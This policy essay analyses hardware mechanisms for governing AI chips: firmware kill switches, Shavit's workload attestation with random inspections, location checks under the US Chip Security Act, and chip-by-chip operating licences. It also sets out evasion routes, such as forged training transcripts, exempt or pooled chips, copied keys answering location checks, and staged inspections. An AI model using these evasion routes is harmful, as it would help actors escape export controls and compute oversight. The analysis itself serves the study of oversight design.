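The risk is lower for simple rules. A link with fewer connections has very little that can fail, whereas a circuit designed to recognise AI training would be complicated and would probably contain mistakes. This makes link-speed caps better candidates for the wiring than workload rules.

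### Does the signing key already give general control?

Firmware manages a modern AI chip's start-up, clock speed and memory. Anyone who holds the key for signing firmware could therefore slow or stop the chip in many ways, even if the chip also has a narrow rule built in. A cap on link speed in the chip's wiring prevents the keyholder from raising that speed, but not from adding a different restriction through an update. On this view, the manufacturer already has general remote control, and a narrow rule gives the owner very little protection.

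Petrie's proposal supports the objection. It would turn H100s that customers already own into chips that need a regulator's licence, possibly within a year and without any new hardware. It also aims to make it easy to move to finer controls, which a further update could add. The firmware would contain the public number that identifies the regulator, so the manufacturer could replace one regulator with another.

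Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia published this statement after a Chinese regulator summoned it over suspected backdoors. The denial may be accurate about the current chips, but a later update could still add a kill switch.

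Outsiders have already tried to coerce the keyholder. In early 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen a terabyte of Nvidia's data. In a message reproduced by the security company Sophos, the group threatened to publish hardware files unless Nvidia issued a firmware update removing the mining limit from its whole 30 series. The demand suggests that the group could not sign such an update itself. Nvidia apparently did not give in, since the limit stayed until October. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reports that the thieves obtained two expired certificates for signing Windows software, and that malware carrying Nvidia's signature appeared within days. The certificates were not shown to include the key for chip firmware.

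The objection is strong against the manufacturer and any government that can coerce it, but weaker against a regulator that has only a narrow power of its own. To do more, the regulator would need the manufacturer's engineers to write, test and sign new firmware, and owners to install it, whereas an official who already had general remote control could simply send an order. Petrie roughly estimates three months for a first working version of the licensing firmware and six for a more robust one. During that time many people would learn of the plan, and any of them could leak it or refuse to help.

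Keeping chips offline gives owners some further protection. An update does nothing until someone installs it, so a data centre with no outside connection can keep using the firmware it has. This protects against a sudden order from abroad, provided the installed firmware has no expiry date or hidden trigger. The protection weakens over time, because new AI software often needs newer drivers and the old firmware's security flaws remain.

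Owners who are online can refuse updates too, but they may face penalties. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to update. If that isn't possible, governments could make the update a condition of favourable treatment when a company next applies to buy chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Attestation would show who had complied. This pressure works on companies that buy chips every year but hardly at all on smugglers, who have no warranty to lose. A corrupt official's likely targets, such as a friend's commercial rivals, would find it hardest to refuse.

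Public records of signed updates would make secret orders harder to carry out. The manufacturer would publish a digital fingerprint of every update in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and owners would check that the update they received was listed. If one customer received a special version, its fingerprint would either be missing or appear as an extra entry. Google keeps such a log for the system software on its Pixel phones.

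But a manufacturer could send everyone the same update, containing a list of chips to slow down. A fingerprint would not reveal the list, so someone would have to examine the code. Petrie wants independent auditors and security testers to review the licensing firmware, because a manufacturer may prioritize keeping costs low and not disrupting customers.

A stricter design would have the chip reject any update missing from the log. Apple does something similar for its cloud AI service, where a user's device sends data only to servers running publicly logged software. On an AI chip, this check would have to be in read-only memory or the wiring, or the next update could remove it. Even then, it would only prevent secret updates. A government that openly ordered the manufacturer to restrict a rival country's chips could still have the update signed and logged.

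## Workload attestation

Firmware can also record a chip's work without restricting it. Workload attestation uses these records so that a developer can prove to outsiders what its chips computed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

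### Checking a training run against its log

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check them using hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a larger set of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a secret file today and prove later that it has not altered the file. The scheme has five steps:

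1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the work and hashes the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The chip stores the hash, and the owner stores the weights. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run. This contains the code and settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. The regulator receives only hashes of these.
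3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of who owns each one. They check the chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and confirm that its logging still works. An owner who doesn't want inspectors on site can send the servers to a neutral place.
4. The developer matches each stored hash to a transcript and loads that transcript into a neutral cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats short stretches of the training and checks that it arrives at nearly the same weights. It can't expect an exact match, because tiny hardware variations add up.
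5. The cluster runs a program that compares the transcript with the rule and reports whether the developer passed.

Shavit's scheme relies on the fact that a model's weights depend on everything that went into training it. To hide a forbidden run, a developer would need a false but innocent-looking training transcript that leads to the same weights. Because owners can physically attack their chips, the scheme also relies on inspectors to spot signs of tampering.

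Snapshots also slow training, because chips training the same model wait for each other. In his examples, Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, which means one every 8.6 seconds across 100,000 chips. If each snapshot delayed the whole run by a second, the run would lose about a tenth of its time. Taking snapshots a tenth as often would cut the loss to about 1%, but after 30 days only a quarter of the chips would hold a snapshot.

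### Forged transcripts and exempt chips

Nobody has yet shown how to rule out forged transcripts. Shavit calls this the proof-of-training-transcript problem. A solution must accept nearly all true transcripts, be cheap to run, and make it too expensive to forge a transcript that differs substantially from the truth. Earlier research on "proof of learning" tackled the easier task of stopping someone who had only a model's final weights from claiming to have trained it. Other researchers soon found ways to fool the proposed tests. A developer hiding a forbidden run would be harder to stop, because it knows the true history and might spend twice the cost of the run on a forgery.

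Some forgeries are simple to prevent. A developer might claim that the logged weights were the random numbers that training started from, or might present one long run as several short ones. The regulator could rule out both by requiring every run to start from numbers that anyone can recompute from a short seed with a known generator. Developers could also log a hash of their data and settings before training, so that they couldn't invent a false history later to match the chip's snapshots. But it isn't clear how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training.

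Firmware also can't easily tell training from other work, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. If a developer with 100,000 H100s exempted 3% of them for 90 days, those chips could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations at 400 trillion per second each, nearly enough to reach the EU threshold.

Software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs might narrow this gap. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but this was in clouds where nobody was trying to deceive the software. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could add irrelevant calculations to disguise the work or divide it among several data centres.

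### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to see only a small sample. If a hidden run uses a share f of all chips and inspectors pick s chips at random, their chance of picking at least one chip from the run is

1 − (1 − f)^s.

If a run uses a fraction f of the chips, s random inspections will all miss it with probability (1 − f)^s. With f at 1% and s at 300, the chance of at least one hit is 95%. This holds for 30,000 chips or 3 million, as long as the run uses 1% of them. But a run of fixed size uses a smaller share of a larger stock. A thousand chips are 1% of 100,000 but 0.01% of 10 million, and reaching 95% would then take about 30,000 inspections.

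The formula gives the chance of finding a violation, rather than just touching a chip that took part in one, only under several assumptions:

- The register includes every chip. Inspectors can never pick a chip they don't know about.
- The picks are random, and the owner can't predict them or substitute other chips.
- Every chip in the run still holds evidence of it.
- Inspectors recognise the evidence, which means that no forged transcript passes.

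The third assumption is easy to relax. If a chip from the run holds a snapshot with probability q, the chance of finding a snapshot from the run becomes 1 − (1 − fq)^s. If each chip saves snapshots at random times, at an average rate of r per day, q is 1 − e^(−rt) after t days. At Shavit's rate of 0.1 per day, q is 95% after 30 days, and the chance in the first example drops only from 95% to 94%.

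Shavit used a version of this formula to estimate how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching runs of different sizes. He assumed each run lasted a year, inspections took place every 30 days, and the chips were H100s working at full speed.

| Operations in the hidden run | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
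| 2.6 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The largest runs are the easiest to catch. A developer would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors would have more rounds to find them. Shavit calculates that even a run a hundred times as long would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%.

Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take 232 inspectors if the worldwide stock were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the number of chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

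A snapshot from early in a run is weak evidence of a violation, because the developer might have stopped before reaching the limit. The estimates therefore apply to runs that use at least twice the permitted computation. A regulator that wanted to catch smaller violations could flag runs at half the limit, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

Companies could also share a hidden run. If ten companies with 100,000 chips each contributed 100 chips, 300 inspections at one company would have a 26% chance of finding any of them. Reaching 95% would take about 3,000 inspections across all ten. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken workload attestation more than licences or location checks, because regulators may not know which chips belong to one run. If the forgery problem can be solved, Shavit's scheme should be less vulnerable than a simple count of operations,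 because the weights on each chip need a full history even if the run spans several sites.

### What Nvidia's chips can attest

Nvidia's chips already attest to some things as part of confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data and model while a chip processes them. This lets a company rent chips without trusting the cloud provider with its data or model. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists confidential computing as a feature of its last three generations of data-centre chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin).

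Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes how attestation works. The AI chip produces a signed report on its state, and the server's ordinary processor supplies measurements of its own protected environment. An Nvidia service compares both with a reference for unaltered systems. If they match, the customer can release the keys that decrypt its model. The check typically happens once, at start-up.

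The customer then knows that the machine is genuine and started in an approved state, but has no proof of what it computed afterward. To get that proof, a developer and a regulator could agree on a measuring program, include it in the start-up check and have it sign a count of operations when the work ends. O'Gara and colleagues consider this kind of use plausible but leave open which measurements would be hard to fool.

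A bigger difficulty is scale, although Nvidia has made progress. According to Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, the H100's standard confidential mode covers one chip at a time. A separate mode for the H100 and H200 covers eight chips and the four switches that connect them, but leaves the links between the chips unencrypted. In August 2025 the B200, a Blackwell chip, was still limited to one chip at a time, according to Nvidia's release notes, but the B200 and B300 now support up to eight chips with encrypted links.

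Current software also restricts how servers can be set up. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for running confidential jobs in containers, which are self-contained software packages, require every AI chip in a server to be in confidential mode.

Confidential mode also slows chips somewhat. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but output fell by 1.0% to 7.5% in its own tests, which measured a large language model answering requests and did not cover training.

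Nvidia's next step is to attest a whole rack. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia describes as "in full production", combines 72 AI chips with 36 ordinary processors. In a conference talk in June 2026, two Nvidia engineers presented a method for extending confidential computing from single servers to such racks (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). They said it was a challenge to attest dozens of chips, processors and switches as one system. They also reported gaps in the standards for attestation policy, and said that components need to be tied together so that an attacker can't substitute one for another or pass off one machine's answers as another's.

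A cluster of 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers or 1,389 of the new racks. Even if each server or rack produced a valid statement, an auditor would still have to establish which ones had trained the same model and whether any were missing. O'Gara and colleagues add that when a model is split across chips, only some of the chips receive the training data. A claim about the data must therefore connect those chips to all the others. Because owners can switch confidential mode off, a developer could attest its legal work and run the forbidden work on other chips with that mode off. Finding those chips would still require Shavit's register and random inspections.

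### Fixed claims and open questions

Attestation can be narrow or general, depending on who chooses the questions. In a narrow scheme, the developer might prove a fixed claim, such as that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations in total, and the regulator would learn only that fact. An open right to query would let the regulator ask anything about the same run.

Shavit's design can support either. The neutral cluster keeps the data secret, but once a transcript has passed the forgery tests, the regulator can compute any function of it relevant to the agreed rules. His examples include whether the training data contain code for breaking into computers, how much of the training used reinforcement learning and how well the finished model performs on particular tests. The chip keeps the same log regardless of the question, so a regulator could add questions without changing the firmware,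 and could apply them to old runs if the developer still had the transcripts.

A regulator can still surveil a cluster that gives only yes-or-no answers, because twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. Even if the questions cover only total computation, a regulator that may vary the threshold could halve the range each time, narrowing the figure to about a thousandth of the original range in ten questions.

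An official with this power could ask whether a competitor of a friend's company had trained on protein sequences, and so learn that the competitor was moving into drug design. A government could ask whether the training data included a leaked document or a particular person's messages. The company's chips would keep running, and the official would not order any restrictions. The harm would come from what the official did with the answers. The measure used for other mechanisms counts possible orders, so it gives this power a score of zero and misses the harm.

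O'Gara and colleagues think unrestricted access to models and chip activity would give monitors wide scope for abuse, and they want mechanisms to disclose only narrowly specified data, with the owner's knowledge and consent. They also warn that fear of leaks could make developers race harder to stay ahead of competitors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor, a programmable rule-checker that would accept new checks only when enough designated parties approve. This would prevent one official from adding checks alone, but enough of the parties could still agree to add them.

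Secret tests are harder to reconcile with a fixed claim. Shavit suggests that regulators keep some forgery tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods, so that cheats can't prepare for them. But a developer can't be sure that a secret test checks only for forgery. The two sides could publish the program that applies the rule and let a trusted third party review the secret tests, but the developer would then depend on that party's honesty.

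The safest approach is to limit what the chip records. A meter that can only count operations can't reveal anything about the training data, no matter who controls the regulator. But it also can't verify compliance with rules about data or dangerous abilities, and a regulator would still need to know which chips' counts to add together.

| Question | Fixed claim | Open queries |
|---|---|---|
| What can the overseer order after the sale? | Proof of one agreed fact | Answers to any question about a run |
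| Can the order single out one owner? | Only in choosing whom to inspect | Yes, with questions written for that owner |
| Who can change the rule? | The parties that agreed it | The overseer |
| What if the overseer falls silent? | Chips keep running and nobody checks | Chips keep running and nobody checks |
| What does it stop or reveal? | Stops nothing, reveals a violation or refusal | Stops nothing, can reveal trade secrets and private data |

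In one version of Shavit's scheme, which does not fit the table, the chip would send each hash to a central server instead of storing it, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. Whoever controlled the server could stop the chips by not replying. With 100,000 chips working together and one snapshot every 8.6 seconds, a training run would stall almost at once. Storing the hashes on the chip avoids this off-switch and also works in data centres with no outside connection.

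### Acting on a violation or a refusal

A regulator can fine or prosecute a developer in its own country that fails a check, but between countries there may be no court that both sides obey, and the injured side may have to retaliate or leave the agreement. A dishonest regulator can also protect a friend by ignoring a failed check. Choosing which chips to check by public lottery and publishing the results would make this harder.

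Evidence may also come too late. With inspections every 30 days, inspectors might find a violation up to a month after training ended. By then the developer could have copied the weights, and Shavit acknowledges that nobody could detect the copies. Continuous sampling with a lower alarm threshold could detect a run before it finished, but someone would still have to stop it.

Shavit describes the system as non-coercive because it needs the developer's continuing consent. Yet he also treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. The strength of that sign depends on the question. Suppose 5% of developers have broken the rule and all of them refuse to answer. If only 1% of the innocent refuse, a developer that refuses has an 84% chance of being guilty. If the question would expose trade secrets and 30% of the innocent refuse, the chance falls to 15%. A fixed claim therefore also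 helps an honest regulator, because innocent developers have less reason to refuse.

As a stronger response, Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a chip's operating licence only after auditors receive evidence that its work followed the rules. Attestation could then stop a violator without a court order. But an official could stop an innocent company's chips in the same way, by falsely rejecting the evidence or by repeatedly asking for more.

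## Location checks and the US Chip Security Act

A chip can also use its attestation key to show roughly where it is. A location check can reveal that a chip has left the country its buyer named, but doesn't stop it from working elsewhere. In December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of verifying that exported AI chips had not gone to forbidden countries. The Act's limits on officials depend on its wording, which later officials could reinterpret and Congress could amend.

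### Measuring distance by delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that whoever sent it is nearby. The check has four steps:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark confirms the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the round trip took.
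4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

If a signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the distance is at most

v × t / 2.

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 km away. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because a smuggler might use radio links, which are faster than fibre, for part of the route.

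The owner can't make a chip look closer than it is. The random number prevents anyone from preparing a reply in advance, and passing messages through a computer near the landmark only adds time. But many innocent causes of delay, such as a busy network or slow signing, can make a chip look farther away. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit on the chip's distance, so a slow reply proves very little. The landmark can repeat the check and keep the fastest result.

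The closer a landmark is to the Chinese border, the faster a chip must reply to it to rule out China. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the nearest part of China, so a reply within 10 milliseconds to a landmark there is fast enough. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 50 miles (80 km). That requires a landmark close to the data centre, because a chip at the end of 50 km of fibre takes at least 0.5 milliseconds to reply, which only shows that it is within 75 km of the landmark.

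Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says satellite navigation would be more precise than delay-based checks, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. The article also reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s. It cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or at most $12.50 a year per chip if a million chips were exported, which is a small fraction of an H100's price.

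An earlier paper from the same institute, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer applies a similar figure to the firmware update alone, which may explain the difference. The demonstration ran on servers rented from Google, so a regulator might not need to build its own.

### What a reply proves and what silence means

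A valid reply proves that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance of the landmark at that moment. That is usually the chip itself, but a smuggler who copied the key could leave a small computer in Malaysia to reply in place of a chip in China.

The reply also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without moving them. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, which supports the Act, acknowledges that location alone can't establish what a chip is used for. It recommends that officials consider other evidence, such as who owns the data centre and how well the centre controls access. The Commerce Department issued a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

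A smuggled chip will probably not reply, but neither will a chip that has broken down, sits in storage or works in a data centre with no outside connection. Suppose smugglers have taken 1% of a million exported chips and none of these reply, while 3% of the others fail to reply for legitimate reasons. About a quarter of the chips that don't reply are then smuggled. Inspectors who visit the places where these chips should be will find one missing about 25 times as often as inspectors who choose chips at random.

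CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reached a similar conclusion after comparing the costs and benefits of location checks and physical inspections. They found location checks more cost-effective, and said the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

### From one required method to several

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. It would also have required exporters to report credible information that a chip had been moved, passed to another user or tampered with.

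Industry groups objected, and Representative Huizenga's later drafts gave companies more time and more ways to comply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement from Huizenga's office. Huizenga then offered the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The amendment's text, published as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 28 June.

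Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the Act needed, approved it on 3 December. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Her sources described the changes to the Act and two related bills as minimal. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, so the details below come from the June version.

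The June 2026 text gives the Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and lists four kinds:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it still controls all its chips
- location checks using landmarks
- any other method that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country

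A company might therefore comply without its chips responding to a landmark. This helps data centres that keep their chips offline, but weakens the evidence of where the chips are. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need only be "periodic", and argues that they should be random or at very short notice. Smugglers who know the date can prepare, as the smuggler in the CNAS case did with his temporary installation in Malaysia.

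### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia may have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who also wants chips to need operating licences. Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

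On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software verifies which chips a company has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. It said the software, introduced in 2025, already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

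Nvidia now requires tracking of customers, so it is hard to call it infeasible. It is still fair to call it untested, because software that works for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers who try to fool it. Coverage is also small. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia introduced it. About a year later, Nvidia required some customers to install it, before any law obliged the company to do so. The Act's limits apply to the Secretary of Commerce and would not stop Nvidia from adding its own conditions to future sales.

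### The clause on kill switches

The original bill did not mention kill switches. Under the June 2026 text, nothing in the Act may be read "to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms "that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

Under its clause on kill switches, the Act does not order the Secretary to require one, but the Secretary might still choose to do so under another part of the Act or a different law. The clause is therefore weaker than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A ban would have used words such as "the Secretary may not require".

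The provision on "enhancements" is the part most likely to give the Secretary that choice. Within two years, and then annually for three more years, the Secretary must assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed. Each assessment must cover ways to prevent tampering and "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" for preventing unauthorised use. The Secretary may then require the mechanisms the assessment identifies.

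The same part of the original bill was much broader:

| | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | One of several kinds of mechanism within a year |
| Methods named for later assessment | Preventing tampering, verifying workloads, changing how illicitly acquired chips function, any other method | Preventing tampering, any other method |
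| Broadest aim of the later mechanisms | Any national security or foreign policy objective | Compliance with export-control law |
| If the Secretary finds a mechanism appropriate | Must require it | May require it |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | The Act does not direct the Secretary to require them |

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted the original bill as allowing "functionality throttling", or deliberately slowing chips. That interpretation is harder to defend now that Congress has removed the words about changing how chips function. A company fighting a kill switch could cite the deletion as a sign that Congress did not intend to allow one. It could also argue that every mechanism listed in the Act provides evidence of a chip's location, which a kill switch does not.

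A company might struggle to get a court to hear these arguments. The June text applies two sections of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control law, to decisions under the new Act. One keeps confidential much of the information that companies give the department. The other exempts the department from most of the judicial review that other agencies face. This weakens a safeguard that Sastry and colleagues proposed. The Act does require public consultation and unclassified reports to Congress, though the reports may have secret annexes.

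### Does a narrow law lead to wider powers?

Location checks would provide much of what a broader system needs. Chips would have keys that an outsider recognises and would regularly contact trusted servers nearby. The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, but the June text does not limit the record in that way.

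An ordinary location check gives the server the chip's location but returns no result to the chip. For geofencing, the server would also have to send the chip a signed result, and the chip would have to stop working if none arrived. This would be an operating licence that depends on location. The manufacturer would have to write new firmware, and Petrie roughly estimated that a first version of licensing firmware would take three months. Once location checks were running, the remaining obstacles would therefore be more legal and political than technical.

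In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman connects the Act with proposals to disable misused chips remotely. Foster supports both the Act and operating licences, so at least one legislator wants to go further than the Act. But the Act's wording has narrowed since 2025, contrary to the function creep that Vipra predicts. This is only weak evidence against Vipra, because her example, facial recognition, was a tool that police were already using.

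If Congress passes the Act in December 2026 with the June timetable, the last assessment will be due in December 2031, and the Secretary could require a new mechanism up to two years after that. New requirements would apply when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so they would not apply to a chip that stays with its current owner. Software changes are less predictable, because Nvidia could send that owner an update at any time.

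A captured official could do some harm without widening the Act. The June text lets the Secretary set requirements that vary "by geographical region and by party". An official could accept a favored company's written statement that all its chips were accounted for, while demanding location checks and repeated inspections from a rival. The Secretary can also add any country to the list of forbidden destinations.

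| Question | Location check by itself | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What can the overseer order after the sale? | A signed reply | Information about a chip's location and user |
| Can the order single out one owner? | Yes, by checking its chips more often | Yes, requirements can differ by company |
| Who can change the rule? | Whoever controls the software | The Secretary within the Act's limits, or Congress |
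| What if the overseer falls silent? | Chips keep running and nobody checks | Chips keep running and nobody enforces the rules |
| What does it stop or reveal? | Stops nothing, reveals approximate location or silence | Can block exports that don't comply, reveals location and user |

Even so, neither the check nor these powers would let an official switch off a rival's chips. The official could block the rival's next purchase or start an investigation, both of which take time and leave records. The rival's existing chips would keep working in the meantime.

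Transformer describes the concern that compulsory tracking could push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters answer that the government could safely allow more exports if it could verify where chips went, and the June text asks the Secretary to recommend such relaxations of export controls. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

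### When a chip turns up in the wrong country

A smuggled chip with location software also keeps working, which is the mechanism's main weakness for an honest overseer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents this as a safeguard, since the chip would go on processing AI work "exactly as designed, even if moved". Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 chips. If those were H100s sustaining 400 trillion operations per second each, they would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and roughly nine times the computation DeepSeek used to train V3.

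The remedy is legal action against the people who sold or bought the chips. Violations of the Act would count as violations of the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison for wilful offenders. Prosecutors already bring such cases without location checks. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But prosecution does not bring the chips back, and a US court has little power over a buyer in China.

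Supporters reply that reliable detection would deter companies from reselling chips. The risk of being caught is currently low. The Atlantic Council notes that officials have historically inspected less than 1% of exported goods for misuse, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia. If every chip had to report its location, the bureau would learn within days that a shipment had gone missing and could use the chips' identities to find the original buyer.

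How well location checks deter smuggling depends on what the reseller has to lose. Suppose a reseller can make $10,000 on each of 2,400 chips, or $24 million in total, and keeps the money even if caught. An established cloud company that would lose $100 million in future business should refuse if the chance of detection is above 24%. A shell company with $1 million in assets would still profit even if detection were certain. Grunewald says that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, and that the shell companies then disappear.

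Detection could still hinder shell companies by giving their suppliers a reason to be careful. A distributor whose customers' chips repeatedly stopped responding would attract attention, and Nvidia could refuse to sell to it. The smuggler described by CNAS set up 2,400 chips in a fake installation for a single inspection, which suggests that smugglers respond to checks. Regular location checks would have forced him to leave the chips in Malaysia, forge their replies or let them stop responding. This evidence is indirect, however, and supporters have not pointed to any measured fall in smuggling among chips that already report their location.

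## Operating licences issued chip by chip

A location check can show officials that a chip has left the permitted country, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. An operating licence would, because the chip would run only while an issuer, perhaps a national regulator or a treaty body, kept renewing its permission. The issuer could refuse to renew a smuggler's licence, and could just as easily refuse to renew anyone else's.

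### How a chip renews its licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a licence that works as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number, and the owner passes it to the issuer.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a message that contains this number and an allowance, the amount of work the chip may do.
3. The chip checks the signature against the issuer's public number and confirms that the message contains the random number it generated.
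4. The chip adds the allowance to a meter, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops, or in some designs slows down, until another licence arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from using an old licence twice. It is 128 bits long, so repeats are almost impossible. Even if a million chips each used 20,000 numbers a day for five years, the chance that the next number matched an earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25.

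Because the owner carries the messages, the chip itself needs no internet connection, and specialists call the method offline licensing.

### Petrie's firmware licence and RAND's slow mode

The version Petrie published in 2024 needs only new firmware, and its basic form uses no random numbers. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, and the chip accepts a licence only if its serial number is higher than the last one the chip used. The licence allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about a week.

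The chip has to record used licences somewhere the owner can't erase them. Spare one-time fuses would work, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds left. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and each licence used one, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years.

In the version from Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a chip without a valid licence slows to about 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely, so the owner can still reach the machine and look for faults. Ten thousand smuggled H100s running at 1% for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020. The fallback would help an honest owner little, since a cluster of 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000 at most.

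*Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) describes a hardened security module that would check a chip's firmware as well as its licence, and block the chip if the firmware was out of date. Owners could not avoid a new rule by keeping their old firmware, so the manufacturer's updates would be as hard to refuse as the licence.

### Ten thousand off-switches on one chip

Firmware checks the licence in one place, so an attacker who gets past that check unlocks the chip. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block has its own random numbers, signature check and meter. It also does a small but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing it when its allowance runs out.

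The blocks would take up little room. Checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors each, and Petrie puts a whole block at 40,000 transistors. The total is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This leaves out the design work. Petrie acknowledges that scattering the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a faulty block could stop a chip with a valid licence. If one block in a million were faulty, about 1% of chips would contain one, so manufacturers would need to test the blocks or build in a way to tolerate failures.

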